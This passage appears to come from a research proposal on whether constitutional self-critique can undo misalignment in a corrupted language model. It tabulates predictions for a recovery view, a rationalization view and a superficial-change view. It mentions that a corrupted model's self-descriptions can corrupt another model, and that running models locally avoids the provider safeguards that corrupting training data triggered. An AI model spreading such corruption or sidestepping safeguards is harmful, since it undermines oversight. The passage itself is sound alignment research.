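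The critiques need to be handled as carefully as the data that caused the corruption, since Tagade and colleagues found that a corrupted model's self-descriptions can corrupt another model. Thoughtful-sounding self-criticism could do similar damage if someone later trained a model on it. Running an open model locally also avoids a practical problem, since the randomly labeled summaries that Tagade and colleagues used to worsen misalignment triggered OpenAI's safeguards.

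### What each view predicts

Researchers should write down their predictions before training begins, because almost any mix of results can be made to fit one of the views afterward. Lower harm on ordinary questions can't distinguish the recovery view from the superficial one, so the cued questions and agentic tasks matter most for telling them apart. Comparing the corrupted critic with its clean copy is the best test of the second view. Different views may also hold for different models. A narrowly fine-tuned model might correct itself, for example, while one with a full malicious character rationalizes.

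| Test | Critique recovers good values | Reflection serves existing values | Only the answers change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm on ordinary new questions, compared with control training | Lower | The same or higher | Lower |
| Harm on questions with cues from the corrupting data | Close to the uncorrupted original | The same as after control training, or higher | Well above the original |
| Agentic tasks and subjects the critique never covered | Clear improvement | No improvement, or more harm | Little improvement |
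| Corrupted model as critic, compared with its clean copy | Almost as good | Much worse | Almost as good on ordinary questions |
| Neutral constitution, compared with a benign one | Some improvement, but less | No improvement, or more harm | Better prose and little change in harm |
| Constitution written by the corrupted model | Benign, and critique under it reduces harm | Permits or favors harm | Sounds benign but has little lasting effect |
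| Most common label for critiques of harmful answers | Correction | Rationalization or failure to notice | Empty agreement |
| Self-reports and revealed preferences | Both return toward the original | Both stay harmful or become more so | Self-reports improve more than preferences |
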